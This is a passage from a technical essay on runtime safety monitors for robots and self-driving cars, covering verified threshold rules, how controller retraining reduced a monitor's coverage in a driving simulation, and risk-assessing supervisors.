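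A real runway can have several obstacles at once, and a long object can be both in front of the robot and beside it. Masson's fuller model therefore divides the space around the robot into five zones and records what is in each. This model has 94 warning states, so the number of candidates rises to about 4 × 10⁵⁶. SMOF's thorough search could not finish in a realistic time. A faster version finished in four minutes but found nothing, because it discards too many candidates when an intervention depends on the previous state, as the full stop does.

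Masson then entered the strategy from the simplified model by hand, and the model checker confirmed that it was safe and permissive in the fuller model. Checking one strategy is far easier than searching through all of them, so the failed search slowed the work but did not make the result less certain. The failure does suggest a limit on the method, since five zones and a few measurements already exceeded what the tool could search, and a street contains many more kinds of object than a closed runway.

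The fuller model also showed that the two interventions sometimes have to be combined. If a low object ahead of the robot and to its right is closer than the braking distance, a full stop alone would not prevent a collision, so the monitor also has to restrict the turn.

### What the proof takes for granted

The model checker proves that the rules work in the model, so the proof depends on the model being right. The collision rule assumes that low objects stay still and that no other vehicle is on the runway, because an operating rule forbids it. It also assumes that people move at no more than about 5 km/h, the figure Sterela used to calculate the stopping threshold. The robot is not responsible for anything that runs into it from behind, although further rules restrict reversing and sharp turns.

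The assumption about low objects is the most open to doubt. Masson's thesis opens with a 2016 accident in which a security robot at a shopping centre drove into a toddler. The child had fallen to the ground, and the robot failed to detect him. A worker on a runway at night could also trip, and someone lying flat might be low enough for the monitor to treat them as a lamp.

The monitor also depends on the third laser, because it classifies an object as low when that laser detects nothing. If the laser fails in a way that looks like an empty scan, the monitor will classify a standing person to the robot's right as a lamp. The engineers would need a separate check that the laser is working, because the threshold rule cannot distinguish this failure from a scan that is actually empty.

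Masson carried out the study while Sterela could still change its design, so the results are proofs about models, along with requirements for the builder. They don't include coverage or false alarm rates for a robot in service.

### When no rules meet the requirements

SMOF also failed on the prohibited zone, but there the remedy was to accept a less useful robot. The monitor measures the distance to the zone and can only trigger a full stop. The robot then stands at the edge of the zone and cannot leave, so the strict version of permissiveness is impossible to satisfy. Masson switched to the weaker version, which the full stop satisfies because it only requires every harmless state to be reachable from the robot's starting state. After each stop, somebody has to walk out to the robot, move it to a permitted area and restart it.

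This is probably acceptable for a rare event on a runway with an operator nearby. But Masson points out that the weaker requirement is imprecise. Engineers can't tell from it whether the robot has lost access to one state or to nearly all of them, and in a large model they could not easily find out by hand.

SMOF could not find a safe strategy for the KUKA robot's gripper. The robot carries open boxes and must not tilt them too far, because parts could fall out. The monitor could protect a box the robot was already holding by stopping the arm from rotating, but it had no way to keep the gripper from closing on a box when the arm was already tilted.

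The engineers tried two remedies. The first weakened the safety requirement so that it applied only outside the storage area. The industrial partner considered a fall inside that area less dangerous because the parts would not fall far. The second let the monitor lock the gripper. With the lock, SMOF found a strategy that met the original requirement by preventing rotation while the robot holds a box and locking the gripper while the arm is tilted. The lock seems clearly better if the builder can afford it, because weakening the requirement makes the proof succeed without making the robot any safer.

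Rules that are safe individually can still conflict. Masson describes a car that must brake when it gets too close to the car in front and accelerate when the car behind gets too close. In dense traffic, both rules may apply at once. SMOF therefore combines the models for all the invariants and checks whether incompatible interventions could occur together. It also checks permissiveness again, because an intervention meant for one hazard can block states that matter elsewhere. The airport robot's four rules passed these checks.

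### A verified rule on shared hardware

Safe-ROS, a more recent design, also keeps its monitor separate from the controller. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) tested it on a small four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear facilities. The controller uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robot software. The controller locates the robot on a map and plans its route, but nobody has proved that it always does so safely.

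The monitor's only rule is that the robot must stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A small program checks the shortest distance measured by a laser scanner. If it is below the limit, the program passes the belief "too close" to a software agent, whose only plan is to order a stop. Another component, between the controller and the motors, normally forwards the controller's speed commands, but replaces them with zero when the agent orders a stop. It lets the robot continue when the danger has passed.

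Benjumea and colleagues used one tool to check the agent's decisions and another to prove that a stop order overrides the controller in a model of the intermediate component. They proved this property of the agent:

G(too close → F stopped)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the formula means that whenever the agent believes the robot is too close, it will eventually believe the robot has stopped. The requirement used the word "immediately", but the model checker cannot handle explicit timing, as Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge. This limitation is serious at 5 centimetres, because with the reaction time of 0.2 seconds and gentle braking from the introduction's example, a robot could stop within that distance only if it were moving at about 0.17 m/s or slower.

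The proof is also about the agent's beliefs, and the agent itself adds the belief "stopped" straight after sending the order, so the formula would hold even if the wheels kept turning. The comparison with 0.05 metres happens outside the verified agent. The proof therefore covers the part of the monitor that was least likely to be wrong, and leaves out the measurement and the brakes.

The tests partly fill this gap. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The monitor intervened so often that Benjumea and colleagues had to adjust the route planner to keep the robot away from unsafe areas, and the monitor still intervened several times. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the threshold. They don't give the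 number of trials, so coverage can't be estimated from this result.

The monitor and the controller also shared the robot, the laser scanner and the computer. Benjumea and colleagues write that in a final deployment the two should be "independent, diverse, and segregated", but that they combined them because their resources were limited. The agent did run in its own environment and use a different programming language, but a faulty laser could mislead both systems, and a frozen computer could stop both. The prototype shows that a verified agent can override a ROS controller, but not whether the agent would still protect the robot after a hardware fault, which is a large part of a last barrier's purpose.

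Benjumea and colleagues also note that stopping does not necessarily make the robot safe. In a nuclear store, it could stop beside something it should move away from.

### A fast monitor with a slower planner

DeROS, a language for writing robot safety rules, stopped the robot whenever it broke a rule. In *ROSSMARie* (2023), Momina Rizwan, Christoph Reichenbach and Volker Krueger of Lund University extended DeROS so that developers could also specify how the robot should recover after a stop. Rizwan's *Safety and Reliability for Autonomous Robots in Dynamic Environments* (2025) reports tests on an industrial robot platform with hazards such as nearby people and difficult terrain.

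In *Reflex-plan*, Rizwan, Reichenbach and Krueger (2025) describe their later design, in which a fast monitor reacts to danger at once and tells the robot's high-level planner what happened. The planner then searches for a way to continue the task. They tested the design in a mock hospital and concluded that it kept reactions fast and reduced failures.

Rizwan, in *Enhancing robot autonomy*, gives measured response times for a medicine delivery robot that met four hazards:

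| Hazard | Monitor's actions and response times | Planner's action and response time | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow down, 0.88 | None | Yes |
| 2 | Stop, 0.34; go back, 0.50 | No alternative plan found, 5.05 | No |
| 3 | Stop, 0.40; go back, 0.68 | Take a longer route, 6.43 | Yes |
| 4 | Retract, 0.49; switch controller, 0.41 | None | Yes |

The units of these times are uncertain. The column headings give seconds for the monitor and milliseconds for the planner, but Rizwan also writes that the planner is slower because of communication delays and the complexity of recovery. The planner's times are therefore almost certainly in seconds, while the monitor's could be in either unit. The difference matters because a robot travelling at 1 m/s covers 34 centimetres in 0.34 seconds but only 0.34 millimetres in 0.34 milliseconds. If all the figures are in seconds, the planner took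 roughly 6 to 19 times as long as the monitor's individual actions.

On either reading, it makes sense to keep the planner out of the first response. A robot that waited five seconds for a plan before braking would hit most things in its path. The planner is useful once the robot has stopped. At hazard 3 it found another route and the robot finished its task, which it could not have done with a monitor that only stops. At hazard 2 the planner found no route and the robot failed to make its delivery, but the monitor had already stopped the robot and moved it back, so the planner's failure did not cause a collision. Four hazards are too few to show how often such recoveries succeed.

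The division also limits what engineers have to verify. If information flows only from the monitor to the planner, and the two share no sensors or hardware, a fault in the planner cannot prevent the first reaction. The monitor can stay small however much situation assessment the planner uses. But if the planner can cancel a stop or decide when the robot may move again, it becomes part of the safety system, and engineers have to verify it too.

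Some of the monitor's own actions also do more than stop the robot. "Go back" makes it drive, which is safe only if the space behind it is still clear. Rizwan lists retracing the latest steps as one way for a robot to recover by itself. This is a reasonable default because the robot has just come that way, but in a hospital corridor somebody may have walked up behind it. The monitor would need a rear-facing sensor and another threshold rule, much as the airport robot needed a third laser.

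*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* uses large vision and language models in advance, while the robot is operating normally, to identify possible failures and safe places to go, because the models are too slow to do this in an emergency. When a monitor raises the alarm, a faster planner works out how to reach one of those places. The robot doesn't have to wait for the models, but its safety depends on their having chosen suitable places and on the planner finding a safe way there.

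## A simulated car whose driver learns while its monitor stays the same

SMOF's proofs don't depend on what the controller does, so the rules for the airport robot would still hold if Sterela rewrote the robot's software. A car's monitor rarely has such a proof. It misses some hazards, so engineers describe its performance with a coverage figure. They would like to keep using that figure as the car's software changes, which may happen often because manufacturers train the controller further on data from their cars.

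In the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, the coverage figure no longer held after this training. In some comparisons, further training made the controller safer but the car as a whole less safe.

### The controller, the monitor and the trips

The experiment used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. The controller was a single neural network that handled everything from perception to the car's motion. It learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good driving. Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of its training, C1 to C5. A higher number means more training, but more training did not always improve the driving.

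The monitor used no machine learning and stayed the same throughout. It relied on a LiDAR, a laser scanner that maps the surroundings in three dimensions. The controller did not use this sensor. The monitor compared two consecutive scans to track objects and estimate their speed relative to the car, and it triggered emergency braking if an object ahead was closer than the distance needed to brake. This is still a threshold monitor, but a fairly elaborate one, because it has to detect objects in the scan before it can compare distances.

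Each of 150 starting points had a random route through 15 other places in the city. At the easiest level, h0, the city contained 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. Level h1 doubled the pedestrians, h2 doubled the vehicles, and h3 doubled both. Each route had four random variations at each level, which made 2,400 scenarios for every stage of the controller.

The controller first drove each scenario without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the controller's recorded commands with the monitor running. They logged every alert but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, which is about 28 metres at the car's top speed of 50 km/h. If the car now avoided the collision, the monitor had prevented a crash. Driving the route again with the monitor on would have been harder to interpret, because one needless early stop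 could delay the car so much that it never met the same hazard.

### A safer controller in a less safe car

The two best controllers were C2 and C5. The table gives their crashes per kilometre and the monitor's coverage at each level of traffic.

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | Coverage with C2 | Coverage with C5 | C2 with monitor | C5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
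| h1 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| h2 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.1725 | 0.204 |
| h3 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.192 | 0.220 |

At h2, C2 alone crashed 0.69 times per kilometre. The monitor prevented 75% of these crashes, which left 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.1725 per kilometre. C5 alone crashed 0.51 times per kilometre, 26% less often than C2. But the monitor prevented only 60% of C5's crashes, which left 0.51 × 0.40 = 0.204 per kilometre, 18% more than with C2. Training reduced crashes without the monitor by 0.18 per kilometre, but the monitor prevented 0.21 fewer.

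The car with C5 was worse at all four levels, though only by about 4% at h0. An engineer who had measured coverage with C2 and applied it to C5 would have missed this. Averaged over the four levels, C2 with the monitor had 0.154 crashes per kilometre. The accident formula with the old coverage predicts a fall to 0.107 for C5, but in the simulation the rate rose to 0.174, so the prediction is 39% too low.

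Training does not always have this effect. From C1 to C2 at h0, the controller's own crash rate nearly halved, coverage stayed at 0.76, and the crash rate with the monitor fell in proportion. With the monitor, C5 also crashed less often than C1 at every level. But nobody could have predicted from the controller's own improvement which of these outcomes would follow.

### Why coverage fell

Terrosi and colleagues explain that the controller learned to handle many of the situations where it had previously needed the monitor. The hazards that remained were more often ones that the monitor couldn't resolve either.

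An invented example separates two possible outcomes. Suppose the monitor prevents 90% of "easy" crashes, such as driving into a parked car, and 20% of "hard" ones, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Crashes are counted per 1,000 kilometres.

| Controller | Easy crashes | Hard crashes | Prevented | Coverage | Remaining accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 76 | 76% | 24 |
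| Learns easy cases only | 20 | 20 | 22 | 55% | 18 |
| Learns easy cases, gets worse at hard ones | 20 | 30 | 24 | 48% | 26 |

In the second row, coverage drops sharply, yet the car becomes safer. Losing easy cases can make an old coverage figure useless, but accidents increase only if the controller also starts to cause more of the crashes that the monitor misses, as in the third row.

At h2, C5 must have caused some crashes that C2 had not. If its only change had been to avoid some of C2's crashes, the monitor would have failed to prevent at most 0.1725 crashes per kilometre. The actual figure was 0.204. Perhaps C5 drove faster and reached obstacles with less room to brake, but the published crash rates aren't enough to determine the cause.

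The theory behind this is older than the experiment. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analysed programs paired with a checker that looks for errors in their output. They showed that coverage belongs to the pair and has no meaning for the checker alone. Applied to a car and its monitor, their formula is

probability of an accident = P × (1 − C̄) − Cov(θ, C).

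Here θ is the chance that the controller fails in a particular situation, and P is its average over all situations. C is the monitor's coverage in that situation, and C̄ is its average. If the controller fails mostly in situations where the monitor works well, the covariance is positive and accidents are rarer than one would expect from the two averages. As the controller learns to handle those situations, the covariance shrinks and can become negative. Because of the same kind of term, engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two complex shutdown systems to find the chance that both fail.

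Popov and Strigini also point out that the only improvements certain to help are those that make the controller succeed in some situations where it used to fail, without making it fail in any where it used to succeed. Nobody can guarantee this for a neural network, because further training may change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the new examples.

### What an engineer can still assess once

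A proof about the monitor itself, such as that it brakes whenever an object is closer than the braking distance, remains valid for every later controller. But people usually want to claim that the monitor will prevent most accidents, and that depends on which accidents the controller is about to cause.

Popov and Strigini distinguish complete checkers, which are specified to catch every error, from partial ones, which are specified to miss some so that they can stay simple. A simple monitor for a car will nearly always be partial. Proving that it meets its specification therefore shows that it misses exactly the errors the specification leaves out. The "possibly perfect" argument from Sizewell B doesn't apply, because a monitor that misses a quarter of the crashes is known to be imperfect.

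For some faults, a single measurement of coverage is good enough. Popov and Strigini give the example of a computer disturbed by cosmic rays. Engineers can expose it to stronger radiation of the same kind, count how many errors the checker catches, and expect it to catch about the same share in normal use, because stronger radiation makes faults more frequent without changing which ones occur. A single measurement is less reliable for a controller that is still being trained, because training changes which errors it makes. Coverage measured by deliberately breaking the controller can also mislead, because the artificial faults may not resemble the real ones.

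Terrosi and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers must assess the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes. To be 95% confident that a car has fewer than one accident per million kilometres, a manufacturer would need about three million kilometres of representative driving without an accident, and would have to repeat that driving after the next controller update.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

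Terrosi and colleagues offer their numbers as proof that the effect can exist, and say the numbers should not be generalised to real vehicles. Their controller was very immature. Even C5 on its own crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres, and a controller that has already learned most easy cases might behave differently as it improves further. They also studied only one training run and one monitor.

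The drop in coverage is better supported than the rise in the crash rate. Each stage drove 600 trips at each level, and each trip ended at the first crash, so at h2 the monitor can have missed at most 150 crashes with C2 and 240 with C5. With counts of that size, chance could plausibly explain an 18% difference in the crash rate, but it is very unlikely to explain a fall in coverage from 75% to 60%. The crash rate rose at all four levels, which makes chance a less likely explanation for that rise too, but the same 150 routes recur at each level, so these are not four independent tests.

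In slides from February 2021 on an earlier version of the experiment, Terrosi and colleagues reported that coverage fell from 0.82 with C2 to 0.74 with C5, about half the drop they later published. Coverage with C1 was 0.75, almost the same as with C5. No other group seems to have repeated the experiment, so it remains unclear how large the effect usually is.

The monitor made every version of the car safer, but the test's design meant that the monitor could not do harm. It raised false alarms in between 0.4% and 1% of safe moments. At the simulation's ten frames per second, even the lower figure means one alert every 25 seconds on average, although the alerts probably came in bursts. A real car that braked each time would be unusable. In the simulation these alerts had no effect, because the brakes were available only in the last two seconds. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a controller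 might also learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely, but that would trigger dangerous braking by the monitor. If the test included such accidents, there would be another way for training to make the car less safe.

The crash count also does not measure severity. A crash counted as a failure even if the monitor had slowed the car from 50 km/h to 10 km/h before impact.

### Proposed remedies

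*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) observes that much research on robot safety deals with fixed systems. It proposes checking compatibility whenever somebody replaces a component, and restoring the old one if the check fails. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether a changed system may inherit an earlier safety claim. It recommends first trying an update in a shadow or canary deployment, without full authority, while engineers record interventions and recoveries.

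In a shadow test, the new controller runs but the old one still drives, so the car never enters the situations that the new controller's mistakes would create, which are the ones that determine coverage. A canary deployment, in which a few cars drive with the update, would avoid this problem but would expose people to the risk. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) calls for joint checks of detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery after any change to the controller, the monitor or the backup. It also warns against raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions, since this can hide a decline in safety.

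Some methods train the controller on the monitor's warnings. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) reports that this significantly improved its controllers. Terrosi and colleagues had asked whether such training would make the loss of coverage worse. It plausibly could, because the monitor warns only of hazards it detects, so the controller would learn to avoid exactly those.

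Training the controller with the monitor switched on might do the opposite. The controller would gain less from avoiding hazards that the monitor already resolves, so it could concentrate on the others. But it may come to rely on the monitor. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 simulated agents with various monitors or none for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, and concluded that training with a monitor always carries this risk. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), such reliance is not a problem as long as the monitor stays on. That argument is weaker when the monitor is meant to be the last barrier, because a controller that relies on it is no longer much of a barrier itself.

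### Whether a richer monitor would escape the effect

A monitor that predicts how pedestrians will move might prevent more crashes, but it would still work better in some situations than in others, and the controller's remaining errors could be concentrated where it works worst. The covariance is sure to disappear for every controller only if the monitor has the same coverage in every situation. If coverage varies, the minimum matters more than the average. A monitor that prevents at least 95% of crashes in every kind of situation limits accidents to 5% of the hazards that any controller creates. Situation assessment would help if it raised the minimum coverage. The test used by Terrosi and colleagues could not have shown the full benefit of situation assessment, because it counted an alert three seconds before a crash as a false alarm.

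When a monitor has complete coverage, safety no longer depends on the controller. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter always keeps an agent within a set of safe states, engineers can train the agent separately without limiting the performance it eventually reaches. A crude monitor can also achieve complete coverage by allowing almost nothing, but the system then performs badly, as *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes.

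Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) tested a more permissive design in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*. Their simulated vehicle had to reach a goal among ten circular obstacles. A monitor predicted the result of each command using a model of the vehicle's physics, and replaced any unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The distance to each obstacle had to stay larger than the braking distance, mv²/(2F), where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its braking force.

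Stolz and colleagues then changed the vehicle without updating the monitor. With a quarter of the original braking force, for example, the vehicle needs four times the stopping distance that the monitor calculates. Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Once they updated the monitor's figures for mass and braking force, the collisions disappeared in every configuration they tested, although the monitor intervened more often when the brakes were weak. The monitor's protection depended on an accurate model of the vehicle rather than on the controller's behavior. This helps engineers, who can measure brakes more easily than they can predict a neural network's mistakes. But the simulation had no noise and gave the monitor the exact position of every obstacle, which no sensor on a street can do.

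A monitor that learns can adapt along with the controller. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a robot arm that left its safe region in 83 of 180 faulty runs, but in 19 when a learned monitor could stop it. Retraining on the recorded runs reduced the unsafe share from 83 in 180 to 1 in 180. The method can retrain the monitor, the controller or both, so engineers would have to measure coverage again after each retraining.

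Learned monitors may also make the same mistakes as the controller. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 language models and found that even models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. It is unknown whether this holds for driving. If it does, improving both networks could reduce the number of hazards but cause the monitor to miss a larger share of them.

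## A supervisor that models the situation and estimates risk

A threshold monitor must assume the worst about anything it cannot measure. On a road, it must assume that the driver ahead may brake at full force at any moment. Rasmus Adler of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, says in innovations-report's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* that his project wants vehicles to understand risk without always calculating the worst case, because doing so slows them down. RPTU's *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones* goes further and calls the availability of vehicles designed around worst cases unacceptable.

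Adler and his colleagues have worked on an alternative for about a decade. *A Conceptual Safety Supervisor Definition and Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Systems* (Feth, Schneider and Adler, 2017) proposed a safety supervisor that assesses the situation while the machine is running. Masson contrasts this supervisor with SMOF's threshold rules. The general approach is called dynamic risk assessment because the vehicle does part of the risk analysis as it operates, instead of engineers doing all of it at design time.

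Feth (2020), in *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems*, argues that a supervisor must model the situation and estimate risk. An autonomous machine will meet situations that nobody anticipated, so engineers cannot analyse all its behaviour in advance. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026) makes a similar case for warehouse robots. The slides argue that, for fleets of a million or more AI-based robots, engineers cannot specify behaviour completely, list every possible fault or rely on a single validation, as traditional safety standards assume they can.

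### From a picture of the scene to a response

The supervisor first builds what Feth and colleagues call a safety world model, an internal representation of the surroundings that includes details such as the position and speed of each nearby vehicle. It then uses this model to identify the kind of situation the car is in, such as another car merging into its lane.

The supervisor then predicts how the situation may develop, most simply by extending present movements into the future. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) describes a monitor for rear-end collisions that works this way. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating movement from noisy measurements, predicts where the vehicles will be after a short interval. A second model turns that prediction into a probability of collision. The monitor issues a warning if the risk is low and intervenes if it is high.

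Risk also depends on how bad the harm would be, so the supervisor combines the probability of an accident with its severity. The same fault can be more serious in one situation than in another. In Gleirscher's example, an airbag that inflates for no reason gives the occupants a shock in any car, but if a person is driving, it also distracts the driver.

Finally, the supervisor chooses a response. Masson explains that Feth and colleagues' supervisor can search a library of strategies for the one that leads to a less critical state. Feth and colleagues also worried that a very simple supervisor would restrict the machine too much, and proposed higher layers of supervision that could trigger more complex behaviour.

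Their framework leaves the choice of method open at each step, so engineers can replace one prediction method with another and compare the results. They based their own, fairly conventional example on ISO 22839, a standard for systems that reduce the harm of a collision with the vehicle ahead.

The risk measures in Feth's thesis had to work in any situation, so they left out road layout, weather, traffic rules and how road users react to each other. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) explains that a later framework, SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment), added these factors because they strongly influence risk.

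*SINADRA* (Reich and Trapp, 2020) represents the driving situation in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects that gives a probability for each effect under every combination of its causes. For example, the network might link a red traffic light to the chance that the car ahead will brake. The supervisor can then predict braking before the car ahead changes speed, which it couldn't do by comparing distances and speeds alone.

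### A worked example: a car merges ahead

The following figures are invented. A self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when another car merges 20 metres ahead at the same speed. The self-driving car needs half a second to react and can rely on braking at 5 m/s². The car ahead might brake at up to 10 m/s².

In the worst case, the self-driving car travels 10 metres while reacting and 40 metres while braking, and the car ahead travels 20 metres before it stops. The safe distance is therefore

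10 + 40 − 20 = 30 metres.

The gap is only 20 metres, so a monitor with this rule brakes hard at once. The braking is usually unnecessary, because the car ahead has no reason to stop, and it may be dangerous if somebody is following closely.

A supervisor can compare hard braking with easing off, which would rebuild the gap in a few seconds. Suppose a collision with the car ahead counts as 10 units of harm and a lighter one from behind as 2. For simplicity, assume that hard braking removes the risk of hitting the car ahead and that easing off creates no risk of being hit from behind.

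| Traffic ahead | Response | Collisions per million merges | Units of harm per million merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Ease off | 1 | 10 |
| Clear road | Brake hard | 100 | 200 |
| Stationary queue | Ease off | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Stationary queue | Brake hard | 100 | 200 |

Easing off causes one-twentieth of the harm on a clear road, but fifty times as much if there is a queue ahead. The distance and both speeds are the same in each case, so a threshold monitor that measures only these has to respond identically. An engineer could write a gentler rule for merging cars, but the car would then ease off in front of the queue too.

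The 30-metre rule is a simplified version of one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of driving rules whose figures engineers fix during development. Schneider and colleagues point out that human drivers often break these rules, so a car that follows them may drive too cautiously, which could even make it less safe. They suggest keeping the rules but letting a risk assessment adjust the figures. If the supervisor assumed that the car ahead would brake at no more than 5 m/s², the safe distance would fall from 30 metres to 10.

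I would still be the same short formula, but its answer would now depend on everything behind the new figure.

### What has to be right

Suppose the supervisor is 99% sure that the road ahead is clear. The remaining 1% still matters, because hard braking is a thousand times more likely if there is a queue. The expected number of collisions from easing off rises from 1 to about 11 per million merges. That gives 110 units of harm, still less than the 200 from hard braking. Below about 98% certainty, hard braking is better.

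The recognition software's stated certainty also has to match how often it is right. If it reports 99% certainty but is right only 90% of the time in such scenes, easing off causes about 1,000 units of harm, five times as much as hard braking. This is a realistic way for the supervisor to fail because, as Ferreira and colleagues warned, neural networks can be wrong with high confidence.

Predicting what other people will do is harder than recognising them. The driver ahead might brake for a dog that no sensor on the self-driving car can detect. People also respond to the car's actions, and a pedestrian may step out because it has slowed down. Schneider and colleagues consider it insufficient to use purely physical measures, such as the time until two vehicles would collide, because they leave out these interactions. But a model that includes the interactions has to be accurate about human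 behaviour as well as physics.

The probabilities are perhaps the weakest part, because the important ones are very small. In the example, easing off is the better choice only if fewer than one merge in 50,000 ends with the car ahead braking hard enough to cause a collision. To be 95% confident of that, engineers would need about 150,000 comparable merges without such an event. They would need that many for each kind of situation the model distinguishes, and ten yes-or-no causes give 1,024 combinations. Schneider and colleagues note that engineers build some risk models from expert knowledge alone. That avoids the need for data but makes the result depend on the experts' guesses.

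In *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, Müller, Jung and colleagues list similar conditions for a drone monitor designed by Hägele and Söffker. The monitor must reliably detect and predict hazards, have adequate models of the drone and its dangers, and use risk figures that stay correct after the design is finished. The last condition is a problem because the main justification for the method is that engineers cannot foresee every situation.

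### Simulations and one real car

Most of the evidence comes from simulation. SINADRA's developers released a software tool and demonstrated it in the CARLA simulator by estimating the risk that a car ahead would brake. *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Haupt, 2025) applies a different method to simulated motorway scenes, in which the vehicle infers its risk from a structured description of the situation and predefined safety rules. Such tests can show that the calculation works, but they are poor evidence of how well it predicts real drivers, because simulated drivers behave as programmed.

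Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, went further and tested a risk-based system in a real car. They designed it for the four most frequent kinds of serious pedestrian accident in a German database, which accounted for 75.4% of 1,541 people killed or severely injured. They focused mainly on pedestrians whom the car detects late, for instance because a parked vehicle blocked the view.

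The car uses cameras and radar to track pedestrians and predicts a range of future positions for each one. If its planned path would lead to a collision, it generates a set of braking and steering manoeuvres. It calculates the risk of each manoeuvre and of staying on the planned path, then follows the option with the lowest risk. When a collision is unavoidable, steering may at least turn a frontal impact into a side one.

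Tolksdorf and colleagues found that the calculations were fast enough for emergencies. Decisions were safer when the risk measure accounted for uncertainty, and steering could avoid some collisions that braking could not. This supports the claim that assessing the situation can lead to a better response than stopping. However, the tests were narrow. A human driver operated the accelerator and brake until the system intervened, and the car could steer only within its own lane. The turn rate was also limited so that a person could regain control if the system malfunctioned.

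Some of this work has moved towards practical use. According to innovations-report, Fraunhofer IESE is applying its method with Hitachi to mobile robots that work alongside people in logistics, and RPTU's project concerns commercial vehicles in pedestrian zones. But nobody seems to have published a coverage figure or a false alarm rate for such a supervisor in ordinary traffic, so the case for its safety rests on demonstrations and the reasoning behind the design.

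### A second driver with the same eyes

The supervisor needs to recognise objects, predict their movements and compare possible manoeuvres, which is most of what the controller does. Each added capability makes it more like the component it is supposed to check. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning* (Feth, Akram and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network to estimate risk directly from camera images, and *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems* (Patel, 2024) also relies on learning. Schneider and colleagues call it an open question whether any safety measures for AI-based risk models can be as effective as those for conventional software.

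The supervisor is also not necessarily independent. Schneider and colleagues propose an architecture in which one perception component supplies both the normal driving function and the risk assessment, and Tolksdorf and colleagues also use a single component for both. If that component misses a pedestrian, the controller keeps driving and the supervisor calculates a low risk for doing so. The DART spacecraft failed in much the same way.

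I think this objection is strong enough to rule out such a design as the only protection. Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the supervisor separate sensors. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes cars with several complete driving systems, each with its own model of the world and possibly some of its own sensors. The systems still share other sensors and the actuators that steer and brake. Separate sensors would help if a camera broke, but two complex systems may still find the same scenes difficult, which is why Littlewood and Rushby would not multiply the systems' failure rates.

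Restricting the model makes it easier to check. Hägele and Söffker limit their drone monitor to predefined emergency actions, which keeps the number of possible decisions manageable. A Bayesian network can also be small enough for engineers to inspect each link, although this does not prove that the link's probability is right.

Schneider and colleagues describe a more promising restriction, which is to assess the machine's own abilities separately from the risk around it. Safety experts work out in advance what the machine can guarantee under various conditions, and during operation a simple logical check determines which conditions hold. They expect this part to meet high safety standards without much difficulty. In the merging example, suppose such a check established that the road was dry and the brakes could deliver 8 m/s² instead of 5. The worst-case distance would fall to

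10 + 25 − 20 = 15 metres,

and the car would not have to brake for a gap of 20 metres. It could gain this without predicting what anyone else would do.

A supervisor can also fall back on cautious assumptions when it is unsure. Gleirscher notes that designers can treat unclassified states as safe until they identify a danger, or as unsafe until they have reason to accept them. Gleirscher takes the first approach because the second can be too restrictive, but the second seems more appropriate for a last barrier.

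Schneider and colleagues report that a neural network's output is often so uncertain that a cautious supervisor would intervene too frequently. One remedy is to combine the estimates from successive moments. This helps with random errors, but in fog every camera image may be misleading for the same reason, so combining them helps little.

### A simple monitor beneath the supervisor

Designers can combine the two kinds of monitor. Schneider and colleagues suggest placing AI-based risk assessment above simpler rules, with a conventional, easily verified mechanism as the last layer of defence. That last layer is responsible for safety, but the layers above it should work well enough that it rarely has to act.

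*Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses a risk assessment method called SINADRA to estimate what a nearby road user is likely to do. The car's planner then chooses a path that keeps the probability of breaking a safety condition below a set limit. If the car breaks the condition anyway, an emergency braking assistant takes over.

How much this arrangement achieves depends on where engineers set the lower monitor's threshold. If they set it at the worst-case distance of 30 metres in the merging example, the lower monitor would brake hard as soon as the other car merged, even though the supervisor had judged the road clear.

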